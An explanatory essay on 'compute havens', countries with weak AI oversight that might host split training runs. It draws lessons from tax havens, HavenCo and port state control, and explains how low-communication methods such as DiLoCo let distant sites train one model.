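# Compute havens: countries with weak AI oversight as hosts for split training runs

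## What a compute haven is and which rules it would weaken

A compute haven is a country where a developer can train a large AI model with little or no duty to report the work, admit inspectors or answer to an enforcement agency. The name comes from tax havens, where foreigners book profits to pay less tax at home. Compute havens matter because governments that want to oversee advanced AI have often tied their rules to computing power ("compute"), and data centers can be built in any country with enough electricity. A developer could also split one model's training among sites in several such countries, so that no government sees more than part of it. Whether anyone could do this in practice depends on engineering, law and the supply of chips.

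### Measuring a training run

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training run is the whole computation that sets these weights. Chips pass data through the network, compare its output with the desired output, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this for weeks or months. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), describes two stages: pretraining, in which the model learns the patterns of a vast body of text, and reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

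Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. The total is the run's training compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Several laws and proposals set their thresholds at or near 10^26 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends such thresholds by arguing that training compute correlates with what a model can do and with the harm it could cause.

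The compute used to develop a model is getting harder to count. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of the total when the European Union drafted its AI Act, so a regulator could count little else. Developers now also use a lot of compute to generate artificial training data, train models on other models' outputs and run reinforcement learning, and current rules often leave that compute out. Anyone writing a compute threshold has to decide whether to include it, even when it was used in another country.

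The chips that do this are accelerators, processors built for AI computation. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Analysts measure the computing power of mixed fleets in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. This measure leaves out memory and networking, which matter a good deal for training. United States export rules use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which goes back to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. One H100-equivalent is therefore 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800 TPP.

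FLOP measures an amount of computation, while H100-equivalents and TPP measure a rate, so converting between them requires knowing how long the chips run. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 10^26 FLOP takes around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 per cent of their peak speed. If that peak is 990 trillion operations per second, the same assumptions give about 38,000 chips, so the published number looks high. In either case, the servers would draw roughly 50 to 75 megawatts, before cooling.

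### Why regulators start with computing power

The standard argument for governing AI through its hardware comes from a paper by Sastry and colleagues. Nineteen people wrote it, including several OpenAI employees. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by four of the nineteen, including Heim and Anderljung, concedes that readers may fairly suspect a bias toward developers. The argument is that building a model takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Anyone can copy data and algorithms across a border with almost no effort, but chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make them easier to regulate.

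Large-scale compute is detectable because a frontier training run (one at the leading edge of capability) needs tens of thousands of chips in a building the size of several football fields. Such a building costs up to several billion dollars and needs permits and a large power connection. But an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and a satellite image of the roof doesn't show which model the chips inside are training.

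Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Most developers rent chips, so in practice a cloud company can cut off their access. Compute is quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, but no one can measure talent this way. Its supply is also concentrated. At the time of the paper, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depended on lithography machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips.

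Moving compute to a haven affects these properties unequally. Concentration is unaffected, because a haven still has to get its chips from the same few companies. Data centres can be detected from above in any country, but regulators depend on the operator to learn what runs inside. Excludability weakens most. An operator can cut off a customer in any country, but a regulator can order it to do so only if the operator is within the regulator's legal reach. Sastry and colleagues add that spreading training over many data centres would weaken detectability. This would depend on low-communication training, a family of methods that let distant sites train one model while exchanging data only occasionally.

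### What makes a country a haven

People use "haven" for three situations that call for different remedies.

In the simplest case, the host country has no law covering what the chips are used to train, though it may know the site well because it approved the power connection and taxes the owner. A developer there is therefore acting legally and has no need to hide. Only new legislation, or another jurisdiction's law that applies to the developer abroad, would change this.

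A country can also be a compute haven if it has rules but does not enforce them. Poor countries may find enforcement harder, since state capacity tracks economic development, as Sastry and colleagues note. But Heim and colleagues find the same weakness among the richest regulators. Neither the 2023 United States executive order on AI nor the EU's AI Act, as it stood in early 2024, came with practical means of enforcement such as random spot checks. By that test, many well-regarded jurisdictions were havens for anyone willing to file a false report. Fixing this would take inspectors and technical measurement, and another statute would add little.

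Other countries have secrecy laws that forbid data-centre operators to tell outsiders who their customers are or what they run, so even a willing operator could not answer a foreign regulator's questions. Such a country might enforce strict rules of its own and be a haven only from the standpoint of other governments. Privacy law can unintentionally create a milder form of this obstacle. The European Court of Justice struck down two successive agreements on sending Europeans' data to the United States, and Heim and colleagues expect similar trouble if American cloud companies must report on foreign customers. The obstacle may be smaller than it sounds, because European data protection covers individuals far more than companies, and it is companies that train large models.

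### Three kinds of rule a developer might escape

The word "haven" also leaves open what the developer is getting away from.

AI reporting duties require a developer, or the cloud company that serves it, to tell a government about a large training run, and often about safety tests and security as well. The 2023 executive order imposed such duties in the United States until its repeal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes going further and letting only developers who submit to oversight train potentially risky frontier systems. A reporting duty applies to the model, regardless of who made the chips or whether the buyer was entitled to them.

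Chip export controls, by contrast, restrict who may have the hardware, largely regardless of which models are trained on it. The United States uses them mainly to keep advanced chips from China, on terms that change with policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), for example, moved sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and its equivalents from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. The licence requirement also covers companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a United States arms embargo, including China, wherever their subsidiaries operate (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

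Treaty limits on training runs are still hypothetical, but states might agree to forbid runs above some size or to allow them only under international inspection. BlueDot Impact's *How could governments help positively influence the trajectory of powerful AI?* explains that if governments can detect large clusters of chips, they can tell whether a party is breaking such a ban. A haven would do the most damage to this kind of rule. While an unreported run leaves one government less well informed, breaking a ban defeats the purpose of the treaty and gives every other party a reason to leave it.

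Most of the recorded evidence concerns export controls. The guidance of May 2026, a typical case, responded to questions about whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had been able to get high-end processors there (Quartz, 2026). Such evidence helps in judging how well anyone tracks chips after a sale, how resellers behave and how closely host governments look. It is much weaker evidence of how many developers would move to avoid a reporting duty. Companies restricted by export controls go abroad for chips they cannot lawfully buy at home, whereas a company that dislikes paperwork can already buy all the chips it can afford and would have to consider the paperwork worse than the cost of moving.

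### Regulatory flight and the case against it

In an appendix of open research questions, Sastry and colleagues write that some measures can induce "regulatory flight, where activities are moved to less heavily regulated jurisdictions". They ask which measures are most vulnerable to this but do not answer. They suggest that customers may prefer the cloud companies least able to monitor them, and that black-market chips in smaller countries could attract malicious users. They also note that export controls create an incentive to build a chip supply chain without American parts, so the original statement of the worry already mixes the two kinds of rule.

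Heim and colleagues build on *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), which proposed that cloud companies check their customers' identities as banks do. They argue that if one country acts alone, cloud companies and their customers gain a reason to shift toward countries with laxer rules. The stricter country then loses market share and, as a result, knows less about what is going on. The riskiest projects have the most reason to leave. Businesses need not relocate, since a developer can stay where it is and send the work to a distant data centre over a network. Some governments may even invite this work, particularly those that doubt AI is dangerous, much as Ireland drew multinationals with low corporate taxes. This is a forecast, and Heim and colleagues call for research on how readily the market would move.

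Heim and colleagues want common international rules because developers might leave, but companies cite the same risk as a reason to have fewer rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises the companies' position, includes OpenAI's warnings about "regulatory arbitrage" among its examples. Lancieri, in *AI regulation*, treats such tactics as normal, since countries and companies both act strategically over AI rules to protect their interests. A developer's threat to leave is therefore weak evidence that it would. The reasons for actual moves are also hard to determine. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, expects construction to drift toward places with cheap power, few infrastructure hurdles and generous incentives, and a country that offers all of these may happen to have light AI rules too.

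The amount of equipment needed is a reason to worry less about compute havens. In 2023 the world had only about 140 data centres with a power capacity above 100 megawatts, by an estimate that Sastry and colleagues cite, and even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waited months or years for large orders of compute. The paper puts the rent for a 10^26 FLOP run at no less than $100 million, though the prices and speeds in its footnote imply about $500 million. *Certified Safe* (2024) concludes that undetected large-scale training is quite difficult and calls the whole problem "shallow". Part of its reasoning was that the few capable data centres were already legally required to report their locations. That requirement depended on the executive order, and in any case it applied only as far as American law reached.

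Heim and colleagues also argue that splitting a run among cloud companies to stay under a threshold would be hard. Each new generation of models has needed about ten times the compute of the last, so if the threshold were just above today's models, a developer training the next generation would need more than ten large providers, and there are hardly that many. The argument depends on models continuing to outgrow the threshold. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took this as very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A commenter replied that the figure doesn't rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more. Both can be right, but a developer whose model stays under the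 threshold doesn't need to split its training run.

Dependence on suppliers is the stronger part of the case against flight. Whatever laws a would-be haven passes, it still has to obtain accelerators that a handful of companies make and a few governments can withhold. Ownership of the chips, once sold, is less concentrated. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, which leaves a very large stock of chips in other hands.

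## How tax havens, data havens and flags of convenience arose and were restrained

Tax havens, data havens and open ship registries all let foreigners use local rules in place of stricter ones at home. They were easier to start than a compute haven would be, because they offered mostly favorable laws, which any legislature can pass, while a compute haven has to buy its chips abroad. Governments have spent decades trying to restrain the older havens, so there is evidence on which measures worked and where the business went next.

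### Tax havens

Laffitte's *The Market for Tax Havens* counts almost 50 tax havens today and none in the nineteenth century. Most are small places with few natural resources. Dainoff's *Outlaw Heaven* calls banking secrecy a "virtual resource" that such places can create by passing laws. Demand for havens came from other countries' rules. Dharmapala's *Overview of the Characteristics of Tax Havens* (2023) reports that Laffitte dated 148 legal reforms in 48 jurisdictions over the twentieth century and found that places tended to adopt haven laws when others in their region raised taxes.

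Wealthy individuals use havens mainly for secrecy. They keep money in a foreign account and don't declare the income, which is illegal at home and works only while the bank keeps the account secret. Multinational companies are attracted by the low tax rate. A subsidiary in the haven might, for example, own the group's patents and charge the other subsidiaries for using them, so that the profit appears where the tax is lowest. This is typically lawful, and Dharmapala points out that companies have little need for secrecy to do it. The haven collects incorporation fees and attracts some real investment. Output per head in havens grew by 3.3 per cent a year between 1982 and 1999, compared with 1.4 per cent worldwide.

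A low tax rate is worth little to a company if the government may raise it next year or seize the subsidiary. Dharmapala and Hines (2009), in *Which countries become tax havens?*, looked at whether this risk keeps badly run countries from becoming havens. They scored 209 countries and territories, 33 of them havens, on an index that averages World Bank measures of political stability, government effectiveness, rule of law, control of corruption and citizens' voice. The world average is about zero and one point is roughly one standard deviation. Havens averaged 0.73, compared with −0.13 for other countries. Havens were also much smaller and about twice as rich, so the paper used a regression to control for income, population, location and region. For a typical country of under a million people, moving from Brazil's level of governance to Portugal's raised the estimated probability of being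 a haven from 26 to 61 per cent.

That estimate rests on 56 small places and is only borderline significant, though the link is firmer in the full sample. Data on American investment suggest a reason for the link. In the better-governed half of countries, a tax rate one percentage point lower was associated with about 6 per cent more investment by American firms. In the other half, the tax rate made no detectable difference. A badly governed country would probably attract very little investment by cutting its taxes.

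The study can't establish that good government causes haven status, because hardly any country's status changed during the years covered by the data. The result may also depend on which countries count as havens. In a master's thesis, Flystveit and Oyna replaced the yes-or-no list with a graded index of financial secrecy and found no significant relationship with governance. They object that the usual lists give too much weight to tiny islands and overlook large economies. Dharmapala and Hines themselves cite economist Joel Slemrod's finding that governance does not predict which countries the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, accuses of facilitating money laundering.

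Where compute goes depends a lot on the customer. A developer that wants to train lawfully with less reporting would have so much money at stake in one building that it would look for reliable courts, steady power and a government that keeps its promises. That points to somewhere like Ireland or Singapore, both on the list of tax havens that Dharmapala and Hines used. Someone who has to hide a run from every government might accept worse conditions, as money launderers apparently do, but would still need the electricity.

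### HavenCo on Sealand

Data havens arose in the 1970s, when countries first regulated databases of personal information and some companies responded by shipping their computers and tapes to places with looser laws. Many governments then restricted transfers of personal data abroad. In *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, Grimmelmann (2012) traces the idea to science-fiction writers and then to the cypherpunks, a loose group of libertarian programmers who saw a data haven as a refuge from government.

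In 2000 a few entrepreneurs from this circle founded HavenCo, a data haven with servers on Sealand, a wartime anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it a sovereign principality, which neither Britain nor the United States recognised. HavenCo would host almost anything except spam, hacking, child pornography and drug-money laundering. It expected its typical customer to be a company that wanted to keep its records out of reach of a subpoena. It forecast that revenue could reach $65 million by the end of the third year.

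HavenCo got about ten customers, mostly online casinos. The firm that supplied its cable connection went bankrupt, and the satellite link HavenCo used instead was about as fast as a good home connection. Hosting with HavenCo cost roughly ten times as much as hosting on land.

The main problem was that the customers were still ashore, which better engineering would not have fixed. If a company kept its email on Sealand but had offices in London or New York, a court there could order it to produce the email and jail executives who refused. Gambling sites had to incorporate in the countries where they took payments, and then usually hosted there too. Criminals could instead rent an ordinary server with a stolen credit card. That left few customers who wanted to comply with the law and would pay a lot to choose which country's law applied.

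HavenCo also had no protection from its host. In 2002 the Bates family turned down a film-streaming business because it feared that the United States would press Britain, which would then press Sealand. Later that year the family took over the company. Ryan Lackey, one of the founders, said that the family broke the takeover agreement within days and kept his computers; Roy's son Michael disputes this. Sealand had no independent institutions to settle the dispute. Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed from too little law rather than too much, which fits Dharmapala and Hines's argument.

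### Flags of convenience and port inspections

Every merchant ship needs a nationality, and the country whose flag it flies is responsible for its safety and its crew's working conditions. Traditional registries require some national ownership or crew. An open registry, which critics call a flag of convenience, accepts owners from anywhere. In the 1920s, Panama attracted American shipowners who wanted to escape Prohibition and American wages. Liberia followed in 1948, with help from former US Secretary of State Edward Stettinius. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands now register more than 40 per cent of the world's shipping tonnage.

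Owners pay modest fees based largely on tonnage, avoid income tax in the flag state, and can hire crews from wherever wages are low. Banks will lend against a Liberian ship because Liberian maritime law largely follows American law and an American company runs the registry from Virginia. The registry kept working through Liberia's civil wars. Liberia fits poorly with the governance finding, and Dharmapala and Hines left it out of their regressions. Its case suggests that a haven can rely on competent administration from abroad if it sells only legal paperwork, such as ship registrations.

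Attempts to reform the ship registries directly achieved little. The Law of the Sea Convention requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag but doesn't define one, and a 1986 United Nations convention that tried to define the link never came into force.

Port inspections did more to restrain flags of convenience. In 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany. Four years later, fourteen European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum and agreed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships calling at their ports. Inspectors hold every ship to the same international conventions, even if its flag state never signed them. They can detain a ship until its owner repairs it and ban repeat offenders from the region. The Paris authorities also rank flags by their detention records and inspect ships from poor performers more often, so owners who choose a bad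 registry lose time. Other regions have copied this system, known as port state control.

*On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) used Swedish records to estimate that an inspection cut the number of faults found at the next one by about 63 per cent. That figure covers only ships that came back. Owners can also send bad ships elsewhere, and port inspectors have little power over ships that don't need their ports. After Western governments imposed sanctions on Russian oil in 2022, many of the tankers that carried it moved to small registries such as Gabon's, and some claimed flags from countries that had never registered them.

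### Ending bank secrecy

Unlike a ship, which has to call at foreign ports, undeclared money can stay in the haven, so tax authorities needed information from the haven. At first, the treaties the OECD promoted let a tax office request a particular taxpayer's records only if it already had good grounds for suspicion. The United States made 894 such requests between 2006 and 2010, while a single Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

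In April 2009 the G20 governments threatened to sanction havens that had signed fewer than 12 treaties. Havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, almost a third of them with one another. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, used restricted central-bank data to follow deposits from each home country into 13 havens. A treaty between a home country and a haven reduced that country's deposits there by about 11 per cent. But two years after the crackdown began, total deposits in havens were unchanged, because the money had moved to havens that had no treaty with the depositor's country.

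Automatic exchange gives tax authorities account data without their first having to suspect a particular taxpayer. The United States began in 2010 with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires foreign banks to report their American customers. Under the OECD's Common Reporting Standard, in force since 2017, banks report foreign account holders each year to the local tax authority, which passes the data to the customer's home country. *When Bankers Become Informants* (2025) reports that the two systems cover more than 100 jurisdictions and close to $17 trillion.

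*Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2018) estimates that deposits in a haven fell by 11.9 per cent relative to other countries after it passed the law needed to apply the standard. Excluding EU members, which already had an earlier scheme, the estimated fall is 27.9 per cent. *Hidden Treasures* (Beer, Coelho and Leduc, 2019) found a similar average fall of 25 per cent from automatic information exchange over a longer period, and judges this effect much larger than that of exchange on request.

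Some of the money seems to have gone to the United States, which never joined the common standard. Casi and colleagues found that foreign deposits there rose by 10.9 per cent, or about $60 billion, relative to other non-havens around the time the standard took effect. They can't trace individual deposits, so this suggests relocation but doesn't prove it. Other money went home. *Lost in Information* (Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues, 2024) found a significant increase in transfers from havens to Norway.

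The effort against offshore tax evasion seems to have succeeded overall. *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* (Alstadsæter, Godar et al., 2023) estimates that such evasion fell by a factor of about three in less than ten years. Havens still hold household wealth worth roughly a tenth of world GDP, but only about a quarter of it now escapes tax, where most of it once did. So the havens kept much of their banking business even as secrecy became harder to sell. These numbers are uncertain. *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?* (Boas, Collin et al.) puts the share of offshore wealth captured by the automatic exchange standard at between 38 and 93 per cent in the countries with the best data. Some owners have also switched to real estate, which the standard doesn't cover.

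### The minimum tax and the blacklists

Exchanging bank data does little about multinationals, whose use of havens is mostly legal. They shifted about $1 trillion of profit to havens in 2022, equal to 35 per cent of all the profit they booked outside their home countries. In 2021 more than 140 countries and territories agreed that large multinationals must pay at least 15 per cent tax in any country where they have profits. If a haven taxes a subsidiary at 5 per cent, it can collect the missing 10 points itself. If it refuses, it forgoes that revenue, which the parent company's country can collect instead or, failing that, other countries where the group operates.

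Governments then weakened this clever design. The *Global Tax Evasion Report* puts the expected gain at less than 5 per cent of global corporate tax revenue, compared with about 9 per cent without loopholes. One loophole lets companies exempt profits equal to a share of their local payroll and physical assets. In January 2026 the participating countries also agreed to exempt American groups from both backstop rules, though these groups still owe any top-up tax that a host country itself charges (EY, 2026). The United States is so far the only country to qualify for this treatment, but others can apply in 2027 and 2028, according to the FACT Coalition.

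A data centre consists mostly of expensive buildings and machines, so the loophole for physical assets still lets a host country tax some of the owner's profit at less than 15 per cent. The minimum tax has the most effect on subsidiaries that exist only on paper.

Governments have also put pressure on havens by blacklisting them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments founded in 1989 to combat money laundering, named 23 jurisdictions as non-cooperative in 2000 and 2001 and told banks to take special care with them. By October 2006, all 23 had made enough changes to leave the list. Nauru, a Pacific island that had licensed about 400 shell banks, abolished them. The FATF now keeps a "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring. Foreign banks impose most of the penalty, because dropping a risky client is easier than paying to check one. *The Impact of Gray-Listing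 on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund paper, estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

Publicity has a weaker record against corporate tax avoidance. Dharmapala reports that Dainoff found no evidence that the OECD's 2000 campaign or the OECD and G20 lists of 2009 reduced foreign direct investment in havens.

### Where the analogy with compute holds

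A shipowner can change flags in days, and a company can move a patent by signing a contract. But a data centre needs a building, a substation and cooling plant, which take years to put in place and can't be moved. Cryptocurrency mining is a closer analogue because it also needs halls full of chips. The need for this infrastructure rules out many of the tiny jurisdictions on lists of tax havens. A territory of 100,000 people who each use 5,000 kilowatt-hours a year has an average load of about 57 megawatts, and the servers for a single training run of 10^26 FLOP would roughly double that. Splitting the run among several sites lowers the load on each one, but every site still needs its own power and cooling.

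Computing work can move over a network, so it could relocate rapidly, as Johannesen and Zucman found bank deposits did, until it filled the spare capacity in lightly regulated countries. After that, someone would have to build more capacity, which would probably give other governments time to notice.

They could also withhold chips, which the host has to keep importing as old ones fall behind. In this respect, a compute haven is more like Sealand, which depended on outsiders for its internet connection, than like the Cayman Islands. This leverage is greatest before delivery, because installed chips will keep running even if the supplier objects to how they are used.

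Like a port state inspecting foreign ships, a government can also apply pressure where a developer wants to sell, by demanding information about a model's training before it allows the sale, wherever the training took place. HavenCo's customers faced the same difficulty, because their businesses stayed onshore after their data moved. But a port inspector can see a cracked hull, whereas a finished model carries little evidence of where or how it was trained, so inspections would depend heavily on records. They would also miss developers with no interest in that market, just as European inspectors miss tankers that never call at European ports.

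The lesson of bank secrecy seems to carry over best to compute havens. Like banks, cloud companies stand between the customer and the haven, and a regulator can't request records of a training run that it has no reason to suspect. Routine reporting would avoid that problem, which is why it appears in proposals to copy these instruments for AI. Countries that didn't join would still be a problem, and one large country that stayed out would probably do more damage than a dozen small ones, because it would have the data centres to take the work. Judging hosts by the number of agreements they sign would also be a mistake, because in 2009 that test led tax havens to sign treaties with each other.

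## How one training run is divided between distant sites

To split a training run between countries, a developer has to keep several copies of one model in sync over long-distance connections. In the usual way of training, all the chips exchange data every few seconds or faster, which is a strong reason to put them in one building. Since 2023, researchers have found ways to exchange data hundreds of times less often, with some loss of efficiency.

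### Data-parallel training

A language model learns from text in batches. For each batch, the chips compute a gradient, which has one number for every weight. Each number gives the direction and rough size of the change to that weight that would reduce the model's error. Applying these changes completes one training step.

In data-parallel training, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and work on different parts of the batch. If there are k groups, they average their gradients,

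g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) / k

and every group applies the same average. The copies therefore stay identical, as if one enormous machine had processed the whole batch.

The drawback is the amount of data the groups must exchange. A gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights (also called parameters), and no group can finish its step until the average arrives. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, this way would take about 5,000 years over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits a second.

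### DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, showed that the copies don't have to stay identical. Their method, short for "distributed low-communication", lets the copies drift apart for a while and then pulls them back together. It adapts federated learning, a way to train a shared model on many phones without collecting the phones' data. One round goes like this:

1. Every site starts from the same shared weights, θ.
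2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others. Site i ends up with weights θᵢ.
3. Each site computes its net change, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ, and sends it out.
4. The sites, or a central server, average the changes: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k.
5. An "outer optimiser" treats this average as if it were a gradient. It first updates a running total of past changes, v′ = μv + Δ, and then the shared weights, θ′ = θ − η(Δ + μv′). The next round starts from θ′.

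With η = 1 and μ = 0, step 5 averages the sites' weights. Douillard and colleagues got better results with a rule called Nesterov momentum, using η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9. Suppose one shared weight is 0.50 and two sites move it to 0.46 and 0.48. They have lowered it by an average of 0.03, so plain averaging would give 0.47. In the first round, Nesterov momentum gives 0.50 − 0.7 × (0.03 + 0.9 × 0.03), or about 0.46. The shared weight moves further than the sites moved it on average, and some of that momentum carries into later rounds.

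In the main experiment, eight workers trained a model of 150 million parameters and exchanged changes every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better). Data-parallel training with the same compute and data reached 15.30 and needed 500 times as much communication. The method also remained effective when each worker had a different kind of text. Exchanging changes every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent.

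Splitting a run still makes training somewhat less efficient. When Douillard and colleagues used the same compute for eight times as many ordinary steps, one after another, perplexity fell to 14.72, lower than with DiLoCo. That takes eight times as long, so DiLoCo trades some efficiency for speed. The largest model they tested had only 400 million parameters.

### How much bandwidth a split run needs

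For a model with 100 billion parameters, a full set of gradients or weight changes at 16 bits per number comes to 1.6 trillion bits, or 200 gigabytes. If two sites train the model in steps of 4.9 seconds and exchange this data at every step, each site has to send about 327 gigabits a second. If they exchange it every 100 steps, the average falls to 3.3 gigabits a second.

Plain DiLoCo needs a connection much faster than the average rate to keep waits short, because the sites stop training during each exchange. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) simulated a model of this size and estimated the connection speed at which sites would spend 95 per cent of their time computing. Their improved version of DiLoCo streams the changes continuously and rounds each number to 4 bits.

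| Method | Average rate (Gbit/s) | Simulated need (Gbit/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 327 | 391 |
| Plain DiLoCo, every 100 steps | 3.3 | 49 |
| Streaming DiLoCo, every 100 steps, 4-bit numbers | 0.8 | 1.1 |

International fibre can carry any of these. Google's Dunant cable between the United States and France has a design capacity of about 250 terabits a second, and exchanging updates at every step would use less than 0.2 per cent of it. But the developer would have to lease roughly four dedicated 100-gigabit channels for the whole run, which is expensive and may be impossible in a country with few cables. Streaming DiLoCo would fit easily on a 10-gigabit line, a common size for a large business. Low-communication training therefore mainly widens the choice of countries and lowers the cost, and a rich developer could probably manage without it between two well-connected countries.

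The bandwidth needed also varies with the run. More chips at each site make the steps shorter, so the same data has to travel in less time. Sites usually pass data around a ring, and each site sends 1.75 times as much when there are eight sites as when there are two. Models such as DeepSeek-V3 need a lot of bandwidth relative to their computation, because they use only a small part of their weights for any one word but the sites must exchange all of them. Even so, in a simulation by Douillard and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 needed only about 4 gigabits a second with their method, compared with about a terabit a second with data-parallel training.

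### What splitting costs in quality

Streaming DiLoCo modifies DiLoCo in three ways. It divides the model into fragments of a few layers and exchanges them at different times, which removes the bursts of traffic. The sites keep training while a fragment is in transit, so a delay of several seconds does no harm. They also round the weight changes to 4 bits before sending them. In the longest test, a model of one billion parameters reached the same loss (the prediction error that training is meant to reduce) as the same model trained with data parallelism, while exchanging 11 terabytes of data instead of 4,418.

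That test used two copies of the model, and more copies make the results worse. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, using one to eight copies and models of up to 2.4 billion parameters. For the smallest model, eight copies gave a loss 3.9 per cent higher than data-parallel training. For the 2.4-billion-parameter model, the gap was 1.1 per cent, and two copies did very slightly better than data-parallel training. They predicted from this trend that two copies would also do better with larger models, and runs with 4 and 10 billion parameters confirmed it.

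The comparison makes splitting look slightly better than it is. DiLoCo with a single copy, which saves no communication, also beat data-parallel training at every size tested, apparently because the outer optimiser is itself useful. A fairer comparison is between DiLoCo with one copy and DiLoCo with several. Epoch AI estimates from the same data that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. Extending the trend, it suggests that 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a centralised run. The loss would be small for a developer with three or four sites but large for a network of thousands of volunteers.

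All of this evidence comes from small runs. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word), so Charles and colleagues' largest run, with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, used about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. A run at the common legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP would be more than 8,000 times larger. The penalty shrinks with size in these tests, but nobody has published a test near 10^26 FLOP.

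Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because much of the work consists of having the model attempt problems, which distant sites can do with weights that are a few steps old. These sites receive new weights occasionally and send back text. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines contributed to INTELLECT-2, a run by the start-up Prime Intellect, and the network that produced the attempts used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model. As developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, they could do a larger share of a run abroad over fairly slow connections.

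### When a site drops out

In basic data-parallel training, losing one group of chips stops the whole run, because the others can't complete the average without it. Operators then have to remove the group and reorganise the rest, or restart from a saved copy. DiLoCo is less easily disrupted. Douillard and colleagues (2023) simulated bad connections by randomly discarding half of the updates that workers tried to send. A worker whose update was lost carried on from its own weights. Perplexity rose by only 2.1 per cent, even when the workers had different kinds of text.

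*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google, goes further by letting the other sites keep training when one is missing. A central program, the synchroniser, keeps the shared model on ordinary processors. It waits for a minimum number of sites to report, which can be as low as one, then allows a short grace period for stragglers. A missing site is left out of that round's average, and the run loses the site's computing power and any progress it had not yet shared.

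A site returning to the run waits for its first update from the synchroniser, then asks a healthy site for a copy of the model as of that update's time stamp. While the copy is on its way, the returning site stores any new updates, and then applies them to catch up. The copy has to include the inner optimiser's records, which makes it about three times the size of the weights alone. For a model of 100 billion parameters stored at 32 bits per number, the copy is 1.2 terabytes and takes about two and a half hours to send over a 1.1-gigabit-per-second line. A replacement site in another country could join in the same way.

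The team tested this mostly by simulating hardware failures. With 1.2 million simulated chips, each failing about once a year, a data-parallel system that could drop broken parts used 58 per cent of its capacity for useful work. A system of eight decoupled groups used 88 per cent, and the resulting models were about equally good. The team assumed the failure rates and trained models with at most 9 billion parameters, but the mechanism doesn't depend on why a site stops responding. If a government closed one of four equal sites, the run would lose a quarter of its speed and could still finish.

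Losing the synchroniser would disrupt the run more than losing one data centre. If the synchroniser failed, the operators would probably have to restart from a saved checkpoint, so an authority that wanted to stop the run would do better to reach whoever controls it than to close a single site. The developer also faces a risk, because every site in a DiLoCo run holds the whole model, and anyone who seizes or breaks into one site can copy it.

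### A few large sites or many volunteers

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) propose distinguishing two terms that people often use interchangeably. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant data centres. In decentralised training, many parties contribute their own computers without central coordination. Both rely on the same low-communication methods, but they pose different problems for a regulator.

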